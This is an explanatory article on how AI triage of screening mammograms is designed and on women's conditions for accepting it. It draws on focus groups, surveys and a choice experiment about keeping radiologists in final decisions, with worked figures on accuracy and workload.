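# Keeping a human in the final decision when AI triages mammograms

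## How are screening mammograms read, and what does AI triage change?

Breast cancer screening programmes aim to find cancers early by regularly inviting women without symptoms to have a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) cites decades of trial data showing that screening reduces deaths from the disease. Two trained people examine each mammogram in most European programmes and in Australia, while one radiologist usually does so in the United States.

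Artificial intelligence (AI) software can score a mammogram for how likely it is to show cancer. Under AI triage, that score determines whether two people, one person or nobody reads the images. Some clinics in the United States and Hungary and the Danish Capital Region's programme already use AI in screening, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Ways of using AI differ widely in how much they leave to people.

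### From image to result

In the German screening programme, a radiographer takes four images of a woman's breasts, two of each, and two radiologists read them independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, she receives a normal result and no follow-up until her next screening invitation. If at least one does, the two readers and a head radiologist review the case together at a consensus conference. They either dismiss the suspicion or recall her for more tests, such as ultrasound or MRI.

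*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how many women reach each of these points. Among 201,079 women whose mammograms radiologists read without AI, 10.9% had their case discussed at a conference, 3.8% came back for tests and 0.6% were found to have cancer. So about two-thirds of the cases discussed were dismissed at the conference.

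England does much the same, with more local variation. The National Health Service guidance *Breast screening*, updated in September 2024, requires double reading, but the readers may be specially trained radiographers as well as radiologists. A service may hide the first reader's opinion from the second. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Some services also arbitrate when both readers have flagged a mammogram, to reduce a high recall rate. The woman should have her result within two weeks.

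Arbitration can spare women needless tests but, as the English guidance points out, it cannot make the reading more sensitive, a limit that matters later for AI. A cancer that both readers overlook will not normally reach the arbitrator. The second reader is there to increase sensitivity. The Norwegian study *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) cites European evidence that double reading finds more cancers than single reading. Double reading also raises recalls when no arbitration follows, and lowers them when it does.

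American screening does not routinely use either safeguard. One radiologist reads the mammogram, perhaps with the help of detection software, and decides the result. Recalls tend to be more common in the United States. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, lists recall rates without AI of 7.2% and 11.8% for the two American studies, against 2.0% to 3.6% in seven of the ten with double reading. The populations and imaging methods differ, so single reading may not explain the whole gap. If software takes over one reading, a European woman still has one human reader, but an American woman has none.

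### Ten thousand women

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians eligible for screening and, along the way, gave them some basic figures about it. Of 10,000 women screened, the programme recalls about 500, and about 60 of those have breast cancer. Of every 10,000 women in whom screening finds no cancer, eight or nine receive a breast cancer diagnosis within the next two years. (Few respondents knew any of this. Only 21% were fully aware that two radiologists read each mammogram and that a third settles disagreements.)

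Those figures are enough to fill in a table for one round of screening, if one takes the later diagnoses to number about eight.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Normal result | 8 | 9,492 | 9,500 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

The 440 women who came back for tests and had no cancer are the false positives. The eight women whose cancer appeared between a normal result and the next screening round have interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer screening detects, here 60 of 68, or 88%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who get a normal result, here 9,492 of 9,932, or about 96%. The recall rate is 5% and the cancer detection rate is 6 per 1,000.

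Even with a specificity of 96%, only about one in eight recalled women has cancer, because cancer is rare among the women screened. Recalling 4% of nearly 10,000 healthy women produces far more false alarms than there are cancers to find.

The 88% is less reliable than the other figures because it depends on how many interval cancers one counts. For the German programme, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) gives detection rates of about 70% between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. At that rate, a programme that found 60 cancers would have left about 26 unfound, not eight. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some grow quickly after a mammogram that really was clear. According to the Norwegian study, experts who re-examine the earlier images knowing where the cancer later appeared can see it in 20% to 25% of cases.

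The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A woman recalled who does not have cancer goes through an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, but the further tests are there to correct the mistake. A woman whose cancer is missed gets a reassuring letter. Her normal result is a final decision, because no further check follows unless she notices a symptom or attends the next screening round, which in the United Kingdom comes three years later.

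### Why programmes want help

Double reading of 10,000 mammograms takes 20,000 readings. De Vries and colleagues put the average reading at 59 seconds, so finding 60 cancers takes about 330 hours of expert time, not counting arbitration. The United Kingdom performs more than 2 million screening examinations a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023).

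Nearly all of that time goes on images with no cancer in them. Yao and Chae describe programmes with a limited supply of breast radiologists and more mammograms to read. Eisemann and colleagues expect more pressure as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. If software could reliably recognise even half of the normal mammograms, programmes could use their readers' time elsewhere. Programmes also hope that software will catch some of the cancers that readers miss, which requires using it in a different way.

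### Where the software comes in

A typical system gives each mammogram a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The software vendor often presets the threshold. In GEMINI, a study of screening in Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues used four threshold settings of one product and assessed 17 ways of fitting it into the service. Each screening programme decides what happens after a mammogram is scored, and there are six main options.

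The last column of the table applies each of them to the 10,000 women, leaving out arbitration. It assumes that routing sends the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms to two readers, and that rule-out removes half of all mammograms and leaves the rest for double reading.

| Use of AI | Who decides that a mammogram is normal | Who decides on a recall | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to two readers | The readers, or an arbitrator | The readers, or an arbitrator | 20,000 |
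| Replacement for one reader | The remaining reader, or an arbitrator | Usually the remaining reader or an arbitrator | 10,000, plus second readings on disagreement |
| Routing triage | One or two readers, or an arbitrator | One or two readers, or an arbitrator | 11,000 |
| Rule-out triage | Software for low scores, people for the rest | People, except where software also recalls the highest scores | 10,000 |
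| AI alone | Software | Software | None |
| Reordered reading list | The usual reader or readers | The usual reader or readers | Unchanged |

When the software is used as an aid, it shows marks or a score on the images, and human readers make the decision. This is closest to the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, which say a radiologist may always overrule AI findings. In a variant used in GEMINI, the software was applied after the two human readers had finished, and people looked again at mammograms that the readers had cleared but the software flagged. Either way, the workload stays the same or grows.

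In the most common design in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, software replaces one of the two human readers. A person still reads every mammogram, but most get one human reading instead of two. If the reader's and the software's results differ, a second radiologist or a consensus meeting usually settles the case. A simpler version skips this step and recalls any woman whose mammogram either the reader or the software marks as suspicious. The software can then trigger a recall the radiologist thought unnecessary, but it can't cancel one the radiologist wants. GEMINI included a more cautious rule, in which the software replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both classify the mammogram as normal. All other mammograms get a second human reading.

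In routing triage, software scores each mammogram before a radiologist reads it. The best-known example is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where the software graded mammograms from 1 to 10. Those graded 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those graded 10 went to two. For the top 1% of scores, the radiologist still made the decision, but the default was recall unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. Because only the highest-risk tenth of mammograms got two readings, the human workload fell by 44%. This is close to the 45% reduction expected if 10,000 mammograms need 11,000 readings instead of 20,000.

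Rule-out triage reduces reading by about as much as routing in the table, but it divides the radiologists' work differently. Under routing, at least one person looks at the images of all 10,000 women, and 1,000 of the women have two readers. Under rule-out, 5,000 women have two readers and the other 5,000 have none. If the software scores a cancer as low risk, a routing programme still gives one radiologist the chance to notice it, while a rule-out programme sends the woman a normal result.

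Some designs automate the suspicious end of the scale as well as the normal end. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022) evaluated one such approach, called "decision referral", in which the software scores each mammogram between 0 and 1. Mammograms that score below a lower threshold count as normal, those above an upper threshold count as suspicious, and only the uncertain cases in between go to the radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues classify this as a design in which the software issues recalls as well as normal results. Their review covered work published up to January 2024, and all its studies of rule-out and decision referral were simulations on past mammograms, so no woman in them received a result that nobody had checked.

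An AI label can inform a radiologist's decision or replace it, depending on whether a radiologist still reads the mammogram. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software classed 56.7% of mammograms as normal and showed that tag to radiologists who used the AI viewer. Radiologists still read these mammograms and sometimes recalled women whose images carried the tag. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if those results had gone out unread. That change in procedure would have made the AI a rule-out triage tool, with the same software and scores.

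Using AI alone extends the same step to every mammogram. Studies include it mainly as a benchmark. Pearce and colleagues offered it to their respondents as one option but considered it an unlikely policy.

At the opposite extreme, some software only reorders the reading list. The American regulation on "triage and notification software", reproduced by FindLaw, covers products that help clinicians prioritise images without removing any case from the reading queue. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared one such product, cmTriage, for sale under that regulation in March 2019. cmTriage flags suspicious mammograms on the radiologist's list. According to its entry in the government's device database, AccessGUDID's *cmTriage*, radiologists remain responsible for reviewing each examination. Software of this kind may get a flagged mammogram read sooner, but it does not reduce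 the number of readings.

### One word for several things

The meaning of "triage" therefore needs checking wherever the word appears. In the American regulation, it means changing the order in which images are read. In accounts of MASAI, it means sending each mammogram to either one reader or two. De Vries and colleagues use it for software that acts as the second reader after a person has read the mammogram, and *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) uses "double reader triage" for a rule of that kind. In other studies, it means that low-scoring mammograms go unread.

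AI triage can mean either routing or rule-out. In both, a score determines who reads a mammogram, but only rule-out takes the human out of a final decision. It does so first for normal results, where a mistake is least likely to be discovered soon. In a single-reader system such as the American one, routing mammograms to one reader or two would not reduce the number of readings, because there is no second reading to give up. To reduce readings with AI, a programme there has to let some mammograms go unread by a human.

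The wording also affects how to interpret opinion research. The survey by Pearce and colleagues described "AI as triage" as a system in which specialists examine only the women who are not at very low risk. This is rule-out, and respondents strongly opposed it. The survey did not include the kind of routing used in MASAI, where a radiologist read every mammogram.

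## What conditions do women set before AI may sort their mammograms?

Pearce and colleagues' survey found that women oppose rule-out triage, but conversation is better at drawing out people's reasons. *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025), which shares three researchers with the survey, reports on discussions with 40 Australian women about four ways of using AI to read mammograms. The women usually accepted the use of AI on certain conditions, but those conditions favoured different workflows when the women had to choose between them.

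### Forty women and four workflows

Each woman first watched three videos, each five to ten minutes long, over six days. The videos explained AI, the screening programme, and how accurate AI had been in each workflow as of 2022. The women could ask the researchers questions on a private message board. They then met online in eight groups of four to six and spent 90 minutes discussing which workflows they found acceptable and why. Four of the groups were made up of women who had not attended screening in the previous four years.

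The preparation matters because few women know how a screening programme reads their mammograms. One participant had not known there was an arbitrator and was reassured to find out.

The options were AI assisting two radiologists, AI replacing one of them, AI triaging mammograms, and AI working alone. "Triage" here meant rule-out, and the researchers did not offer routing as an option.

Two papers draw on these discussions with the same 40 women, so they count as one piece of evidence. Carter, Popic and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions and reviewed seven earlier studies in *Women’s views on using artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Popic and colleagues then examined how the conditions shaped the women's choices.

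### What the women asked for

All the women, whether or not they were keen on AI, wanted radiologists to remain central. They credited radiologists with experience, intuition and flexibility, and wanted someone who could explain results and take responsibility for mistakes. One asked whom she could blame if a robot got it wrong. Another pointed out that radiologists also teach, so a screening programme that stopped using them might create shortages elsewhere.

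Carter, Carolan and colleagues (2023), in *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, spoke with 50 women in mid-2021. In all eight groups, women insisted that human experts stay central. Some of their reasons rested on a misunderstanding. Women often imagined that AI would replace the radiographer who takes the images, and that they would lose the touch and conversation they valued. Software that reads mammograms does not replace the radiographer, and women do not normally meet the radiologist who reads their images, as one participant remarked. The wish for human contact is therefore a poor argument for human reading. Women also gave reasons that do not depend on this misunderstanding. They wanted an expert to look at odd or borderline cases, a person to be responsible for the final decision, and enough skilled readers to remain to take over if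 the software failed.

A second condition was evidence that AI improves accuracy. The women in the 2021 study wanted AI to do better than the existing service before it was introduced, with 5, 10 or even 20 years of testing alongside normal reading. When the researchers asked what women would care about most, 35 of the 50 chose fewer mistakes, and value for money came last.

The women consulted in 2022 had seen figures, and many were unimpressed. They asked for trials and for examples from programmes abroad, though some did not want to take part in a trial themselves. Trials need participants, who would give up the least if both radiologists stayed and the software were added as a third reader.

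When asked how accurate AI must be, some women said as good as a radiologist, some said better, and others named figures from 95% to 100%. Those figures are hard to use because most women screened don't have cancer. In the worked example above, 9,932 of the 10,000 women had no cancer, so software that called every mammogram normal would be right 99% of the time and miss every cancer. If the women meant sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, 100% is more than two radiologists achieve.

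For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women in February 2023 at a Stockholm hospital where software was already acting as a third reader in a trial. The women forgave radiologists' mistakes as human, but most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two explained this expectation by saying that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, whereas software can repeat the same error systematically. The risk of repeated errors is a good reason to monitor software closely after its introduction, but a weaker one for rejecting software that makes fewer errors overall.

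Women also wanted AI to be introduced slowly. Some of the 40 still saw it as science fiction. One recalled the household machines that television had promised her generation and said that her own washing machine "washes and wrings. It doesn't fold." Others feared that women would stop attending if a programme simply announced that machines had replaced doctors. They proposed that programmes be open about AI's role and let women opt out. Information seemed to help, since both self-rated knowledge and support for AI rose during the study.

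The last condition was that services have a good reason for introducing AI. The researchers had told the women that screening services were interested in AI because radiologists were scarce. Some women suspected that the motive was cost-cutting or enthusiasm for a new product. Others believed in the shortage but asked why services were not training more radiologists. Even those who accepted AI as a remedy did not want it to eliminate jobs merely because it could. According to Carter and colleagues, this condition and the wish for time appeared less often in earlier research. The study's design may have encouraged both, because women who hear a justification for AI are likely to examine it.

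English women wanted many of the same things. For *Acceptability of artificial intelligence in breast screening*, Gatting, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) held 12 focus groups with 64 women in November 2022. The women wanted thorough research, a staggered introduction, continued human involvement and as much double-checking as possible. They said little about who would be accountable for errors, a subject that came up readily in Australia.

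### How the conditions shaped the verdicts

The Australian women all rejected AI working alone. They found it unfamiliar, thought it did not yet perform well enough, and worried that radiologists would lose their jobs and skills and that nobody would be accountable. Some thought it might become acceptable in 10 or 20 years, while others thought it never would.

Women who put control and familiarity first liked the option of using AI as an aid, because two radiologists would still read every mammogram. The evidence mostly didn't change their minds. When the moderator pressed them on the risk of extra false positives, some trusted the radiologists to rule them out. Other women rejected the same workflow because they, too, wanted human control. They argued that two radiologists who have both seen the software's marks no longer judge independently. They also noticed that this option would do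 nothing about a shortage of radiologists.

Replacing one radiologist with AI was the compromise. A radiologist would still see each mammogram, the programme would need fewer radiologists, and the arrangement resembled the existing one. Some supporters were also reassured by evidence that arbitration could reduce false positives. Critics, most of whom preferred AI as an aid, objected to software making any decision on its own.

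Opinions varied most about triage. Women who took the shortage seriously and gave weight to the accuracy figures tended to like it. Others found it too strange, or strongly opposed letting software remove any mammogram from a radiologist's list. One woman in England said going straight from the present system to triage seemed "a bit too risky".

Some women thought AI was inevitable and chose the workflow they expected health services to find realistic, not necessarily the one they wanted. Programmes would overstate public support if they cited these answers as evidence of it.

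### Two meanings of human control

Women were split over triage largely because they disagreed about what people must control. Some thought human control meant having a person judge every mammogram. Others thought it meant using human expertise where it is most needed, on complex and high-risk mammograms, and leaving very low-risk ones to software. The second group liked that a programme could choose its own threshold and adjust it as performance became clearer.

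The two ideas make different demands on a workflow. The table adds routing, which the women did not discuss.

| Workflow | A person judges every mammogram | People go where they are most needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to two readers | Yes, if the readers still think for themselves | No, every mammogram gets the same attention |
| Replacement for one reader | Yes, but usually one person instead of two | Partly, since extra readings go to disagreements |
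| Routing triage | Yes, but usually one person instead of two | Largely, since second readings go to high scores |
| Rule-out triage | No | Yes, if people set and monitor the threshold |
| AI alone | No | No |

A woman who wants a person to judge every mammogram may consistently accept one reader instead of two. She gives up some scrutiny, but somebody has still looked at her images and can answer for the result. All 16 women in the Stockholm interviews would accept AI on roughly this basis, as long as one radiologist took part in the first round of reading.

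Her view is weaker if it rests on risk alone. Popic and colleagues found that some women thought every mammogram was equally likely to get a wrong result. If software can pick out a large group with very few cancers, that premise is false, and the case for having a radiologist read them all weakens. Responsibility is a stronger basis for her view, because a low risk of error doesn't mean that a person made the decision. But a radiologist who approves whatever the software calls normal adds little more than a name to the result, and some women opposed AI as an aid because they worried this would happen.

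Supporters of rule-out triage face a different difficulty, because they cannot claim that a human decides every case. They can claim that people control the rule by choosing the threshold, watching for missed cancers and changing the setting when it fails. That position is coherent, but it commits a programme to substantial work. A service that accepts the vendor's preset threshold and never checks the results has given up human control in this sense too.

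Both views are internally consistent. The first group wants control over each decision, while the second wants control over the system that produces the decisions. Routing would give the first group what it asks for and the second much of what it asks for. It would also save nearly as much work as rule-out, but one radiologist would still spend much of their time on mammograms with almost no chance of cancer, which supporters of triage wanted to avoid. We don't know whether either group would accept routing, because nobody asked them.

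### Checking a sample, and opting out

Some women who objected to triage suggested, as a compromise, that radiologists review some of the mammograms the software had cleared. They proposed this as quality control or as a way to make triage more acceptable.

If a radiologist read a random 5% of the mammograms that software had cleared, the programme would learn how often its software fails and could lower the threshold, but most of the women with a missed cancer would still receive a normal result. Suppose software clears 5,000 of 10,000 women, and two of those 5,000 have a cancer that a radiologist would have spotted. The radiologist would read 250 mammograms and have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the two cancers. In a programme of a million women, the same check would take 25,000 readings and find about 10 of 200 such cancers.

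Sample checks therefore suit women who want people to control the system, but they do little for a woman who wants a person to judge her own mammogram. Opting out gives her a human reading, although it provides the programme with almost no information about how the software performs on everyone else.

The participant who argued most fully for this choice was thinking of older women, some of whom had no concept of AI or were against it. She said a programme could not "just throw them in at the deep end". Some women in the 2021 groups also wanted to choose between a human and an AI reading, or to ask for a second opinion on an AI decision. Some of them saw contesting a result as a way to get a human review. The English groups wanted participation to be optional at the start.

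An opt-out might also protect attendance. Without one, a woman who distrusts the software can avoid it only by skipping screening or going elsewhere. The Swedish interviewees said they would not give up mammography over AI, but they were already at the clinic and had high trust in the health system. Their answers don't show how many women would refuse an AI reading if they could still be screened.

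The number of extra readings would depend on how many women refused AI triage. If a fifth chose two human readers, rule-out in the earlier example would need 12,000 readings per 10,000 women instead of 10,000, still 8,000 fewer than ordinary double reading. A programme could accommodate a modest number of refusals, and it would learn from them how far women trusted the new arrangement. These figures don't settle whether women have a legal right to refuse.

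### Why evidence persuaded only some women

The moderator asked the women whether the figures on AI's performance had changed their minds. Those who were open to several workflows often used the evidence to choose among them, and tended to choose triage, followed by replacing one radiologist. Women who thought that a person should read every mammogram were no more inclined towards triage after hearing that it was safe.

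A good trial should reassure a woman who fears that software will miss her cancer, but even a perfect one would not resolve the objection that nobody will have looked at her mammogram. Popic and colleagues therefore expect that better accuracy alone will not persuade all women to let AI make final decisions while clinicians are available to make them. Some women would accept AI if it were necessary to keep the service running, so a severe shortage of readers might persuade people whom accuracy figures could not.

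Women who opposed triage on principle also tended to question the evidence for it. They may have discounted figures they did not like, or they may equally have been right to be cautious in 2022, before results from the first prospective screening trials were available. The discussions do not show which explanation is correct, but discussions with similar groups who have seen the later trials might.

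Women's knowledge of errors also affects what they ask for. The English groups worried about missed cancers and expressed no concern about false positives. The Swedish women, after hearing about the trade-off, still preferred more recalls to more missed cancers and wanted the software set to be highly sensitive. The Australians had seen figures for each workflow and disagreed about which error was worse. Those most anxious to avoid false positives were more likely to favour triage or replacing one reader with AI.

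Personal experience can persuade women to accept AI when figures do not. Omori, Basnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, interviewed 26 clients of the screening programme in Victoria during 2022 and classed 13 as enthusiasts. One had had successful robotic knee surgery, and another's husband had been saved by what she described as an AI-operated defibrillator, though neither device has much to do with reading mammograms. An 81-year-old who at first preferred a human reader said after discussing it that she would happily go with the computer, but another woman still wanted a person after a similar discussion.

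### Who took part

A sample of forty women is enough to bring out the reasons people have, but not to show how common each reason is. Popic and colleagues chose not to count how many women took each side because such counts are considered inappropriate in their method of analysis, so "some women" could mean 5 or 15. The participants were younger, more often university-educated and more often born in Australia than Australian women of screening age in general. The Swedish study was smaller, with only 16 of the 63 invited women taking part.

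The exclusions may matter more. Popic and colleagues left out any woman who had ever had breast cancer, or whose close relative or close friend had, because they wanted the views of ordinary screening participants and a diagnosis changes how a woman sees screening. But this rule excludes many ordinary participants. In the Serbian focus groups reported in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026), 12 of the 17 women knew of a breast cancer diagnosis in their immediate circle.

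Women who have had a breast cancer diagnosis do not seem to want people removed from the process. In the 2021 groups, 12 such women met separately from the others, and they were just as clear in demanding human experts. One of the enthusiasts in Victoria was keener on AI because her doctor had found cancer less than a year after she received an all-clear. She wished AI had also examined her earlier mammogram, but she still wanted a radiologist as well as AI to read future ones.

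All the Australian and English discussions took place in 2021 or 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and before the main screening trials reported. Newer studies show no sign that women have dropped the condition of human control. Most of the Serbian women, who met in August 2024, would not trust a reading by AI, and the few who accepted one wanted the doctor's opinion to be final. In a British survey published in 2026, *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, fewer than half of the respondents accepted AI-assisted triage, and they also strongly emphasised oversight by clinicians.

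## How much do women value a human reading over accuracy or speed?

Ordinary surveys show fairly well how many women want a person to read their mammograms. Measuring how much accuracy or speed they would give up for this requires a survey that makes people trade one thing for another, like the one Pearce and colleagues ran.

### With a radiologist, not instead of one

Between February and August 2023, a Dallas hospital offered a survey to screening patients. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* that 71.0% of the 518 respondents preferred AI as a second reader. Only 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone. One radiologist usually reads each American mammogram, so most of these patients wanted more scrutiny than they get now.

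Of the women surveyed, 57.1% would wait between several hours and a few days for a radiologist's review, while 19.5% wanted an immediate result from AI.

If AI reported something abnormal, 88.9% of these patients wanted a radiologist to check before they scheduled more tests. If a radiologist reported it, only 51.3% wanted AI to check. But they would act on a warning from AI almost as readily as on one from a radiologist. When the two disagreed, 92.6% would go for tests if only the AI had found something abnormal, and 94.2% would if only the radiologist had.

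Only 14.8% of the patients screened in those months answered, and two-thirds of respondents were college graduates. Respondents with more than a college degree had about twice the odds of accepting AI as less educated respondents, so the clinic's patients as a whole may be more reluctant than the respondents were. Black respondents had less than half the odds of accepting AI that white respondents had, and they worried more about bias.

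European surveys mostly find that respondents want a radiologist involved. AuntMinnie's *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* reports that 77.8% of 922 women questioned in the Netherlands in April 2020 thought a radiologist must also look when a computer examines a mammogram. In an Italian survey of 800 people, which Ozcan and colleagues cite, 94% wanted radiologists always to write their own report. A Swedish survey that Omori and colleagues describe looks like a partial exception. It found strong support even for fully autonomous reading, although respondents still trusted a doctor and AI together the most.

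The largest of these surveys covered 8,355 women invited to the Norwegian screening programme. They preferred a reading by one radiologist with AI, according to *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The most common main worry was that machines would take over and human interaction would disappear (30.2%), followed by an overlooked cancer (25.4%).

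In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic. Most said they would still prefer a radiologist if AI were more accurate (66.1%) or more efficient (75.4%), though accuracy would change more minds. Half of these patients had come about a symptom and a quarter had already had breast cancer, so they are not a typical screening population. The question also didn't specify how much more accurate the AI would be, and patients might answer differently if the radiologist missed ten more cancers per 10,000 women rather than one.

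*Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, a British survey conducted between August and December 2025, suggests a similar preference. Of its 120 respondents, 78% said a clinician's confirmation of the AI's findings would make them more comfortable, while only 42.4% said the same of testing in large trials. The sample came from two breast clinics and included at least 12 men.

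### What respondents understood by triage

Half of the British respondents accepted AI alongside clinicians for reading scans. Fifty-two respondents (44.5%) accepted AI-assisted triage, 26 did not, and the others were neutral, unsure or gave no answer. The paper does not define triage, so it is unclear what they were accepting. Its introduction discusses software that triages referrals, which is a different job from sorting mammograms.

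The same problem affects much of the survey evidence. The Dallas and Irish surveys report no question on triage, and only two of the five surveys below clearly describe a particular kind of triage.

| Survey | Meaning of "triage" | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, 2020 | Rule-out, with uncertain and abnormal images going to a specialist | About 75% approved |
| Netherlands, 2020 | Not defined where Pearce and colleagues cite it | 32% agreed, 42% disagreed |
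| Norway | Not defined in AuntMinnie's account | More than half would join a study |
| Britain, 2025 | Not defined, perhaps sorting referrals | 44.5% accepted |
| Australia, published 2025 | Rule-out | Strong preference against |

The Dutch figures show why the definition matters. If 77.8% of women thought a radiologist must also look and 32% accepted triage, at least 9.8% agreed with both, although no programme could adopt both policies together. Either these women did not take triage to mean that some mammograms would go unread by a radiologist, or they did not notice the conflict, which an agree-or-disagree survey does not require them to resolve.

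None of the five clearly asked about routing triage.

Surprisingly, women in Aberdeen approved of the kind of triage that Australians rejected. In *Screening participants’ attitudes to the introduction of artificial intelligence in breast screening*, De Vries, Morrissey and colleagues (2021) gave a paper questionnaire to 364 women attending screening in October 2020, and 187 returned it. Under the triage option, women whose scans were very likely to be normal would not be invited back, and a specialist would review the images if the AI's result was uncertain or abnormal. Significantly more women approved of this option than objected to it.

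Of 152 women surveyed, 75% approved of rule-out triage, compared with 82.9% for AI replacing one reader and 84.2% for AI helping two readers. These figures are from AuntMinnieEurope's *Most women support AI use in breast screening, U.K. survey finds* (2021), and appear to be an earlier count of the same questionnaire.

The wording of the questionnaires probably contributed to the difference between the Scottish and Australian results. Scottish respondents read that doubtful cases would go to a specialist, while Australian respondents read that specialists would examine only women "NOT at 'very low risk'". The workflow is much the same, but the Scottish wording draws attention to the specialist review and the Australian wording to the women nobody checks. The Scottish respondents were also all attending screening, whereas a third of the Australians had never attended.

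More importantly, respondents can approve of one option without giving up another, so a woman can approve of triage and still choose two specialists whenever she is offered them. In Aberdeen, triage also came behind the options with more human reading, so the two surveys may not conflict.

### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, Pearce and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that Australia was introducing AI into breast screening and to choose between pairs of possible services. Each service had six features: the role of AI, its accuracy, who owned it, how well its data represented women, how the programme used personal data, and the wait for results. One service might offer AI triage with results in two days, while the other might offer reading by two specialists with results in two weeks. One service was rarely better on every feature, so each choice shows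 something about what the respondent would give up.

Each respondent answered eight such questions from a set of 32, plus two that tested their attention. One attention question offered a service that was plainly better than the alternative, and 91% chose it. The second repeated an earlier question, and 74% gave the same answer both times.

The researchers then estimated a weight for each feature. In the model they used, a service's score is the sum of its weights, and the chance that someone picks service A over service B is

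e^A / (e^A + e^B),

where A and B are the two scores. Equal scores give each service a 50% chance. The weights have no natural unit, but dividing one by another gives a rate of exchange. Each extra day of waiting had a weight of −0.030, and triage had a weight of −0.628 compared with two specialists who both see the AI's results. So

0.628 / 0.030 ≈ 21 days.

On average, respondents would want their results 21 days sooner to accept triage in place of two specialists. The table gives the number of days for other features, along with the equivalent in accuracy. Each point of accuracy means the software is better than another 1% of radiologists, and it had a weight of 0.022. The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming the two services are otherwise identical.

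| Feature | Weight | Days sooner to compensate | Accuracy points to compensate | Would choose it over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and AI | −0.300 | 10 | 14 | 43% |
| Rule-out triage | −0.628 | 21 | 29 | 35% |
| AI alone | −1.153 | 39 | 52 | 24% |
| Software owned by an international company for profit | −0.840 | 28 | 38 | 30% |

The baseline for the first three rows is two specialists with AI, and for the last it is non-profit ownership by the Australian health department. (The 39 days are the researchers' figure. The rounded weights give 38.)

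Respondents disliked triage in which specialists don't look at low-risk mammograms, but they minded a foreign company profiting from the software more, as the last row shows. How the service used their data made no measurable difference.

### Can speed or accuracy buy triage?

Australian women currently wait about 14 days for their results, so no programme can provide the 21-day reduction needed to compensate the average respondent for triage through speed alone. If triage cut the wait to two days, the shortest in the survey, that would be worth 12 × 0.030, or 0.36, a little over half of what is needed. About 43% would then choose triage over two specialists with the usual wait, up from 35%.

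Cutting the wait by 10 days to make up for replacing one reader is at least possible. If results came in two days instead of 14, women would very slightly prefer a service with one specialist and AI to one with two specialists.

These numbers of days are approximate. The survey offered waits of two, seven and 14 days, so respondents never considered a saving of 21 days, and the calculation assumes that every day counts equally. The weight for waiting is also uncertain. At the ends of its 95% confidence interval, the wait would have to be about 17 or 27 days shorter to offset triage, though both are still more than 14.

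The comparison is also with two specialists who use AI. Every option in the survey included AI, so the results don't show how women would choose between triage and double reading as it is now.

Accuracy can do more than speed. Moving from software that beats 75% of radiologists to software that beats all of them is worth 25 × 0.022, or 0.55. That nearly cancels the weight of triage, and a result one week sooner would more than make up the difference. (Pearce and colleagues write that respondents would wait an extra week for a 5% gain in accuracy. Their published weights imply about four days for 5 points, and a week for 10.)

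But a programme with excellent software can also give it to two specialists, and the average respondent would still prefer that to triage. Accuracy is a reason to choose triage only if the realistic alternative is worse, either because the programme has too few radiologists or because people overrule the software when it is right. Respondents were not told which of these applied.

The description "more accurate than 95% of radiologists" also didn't include how many cancers the whole service would miss. A woman could reasonably suppose that two specialists with AI would catch more cancers than triage using the same AI. Her choice would then reflect a belief about safety as well as a wish for human judgement, and the 21 days would overstate how much she values the human reading itself.

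The experiment did not offer routing triage as an option, but it gives a rough idea of how women might view it. Under routing, one radiologist and AI read most women's mammograms, and respondents would accept that arrangement in exchange for getting results 10 days sooner. If women judge routing by who looks at their images, they should dislike it about half as much as rule-out.

### Three groups behind the average

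The average of 21 days represents very few respondents. Pearce and colleagues also fitted a latent class model, which groups respondents who chose in similar ways, and found three groups. Dividing a group's weight for a reading arrangement by its weight for waiting gives the extra wait its members would accept for that arrangement, and this differed greatly between the groups.

| Group | Share of sample | Weight of triage | Days sooner to accept triage | Days sooner to accept one specialist and AI |
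|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above all | 40% | −0.169 | 4 | 8 |
| AI averse | 42% | −1.387 | 50 | 15 |
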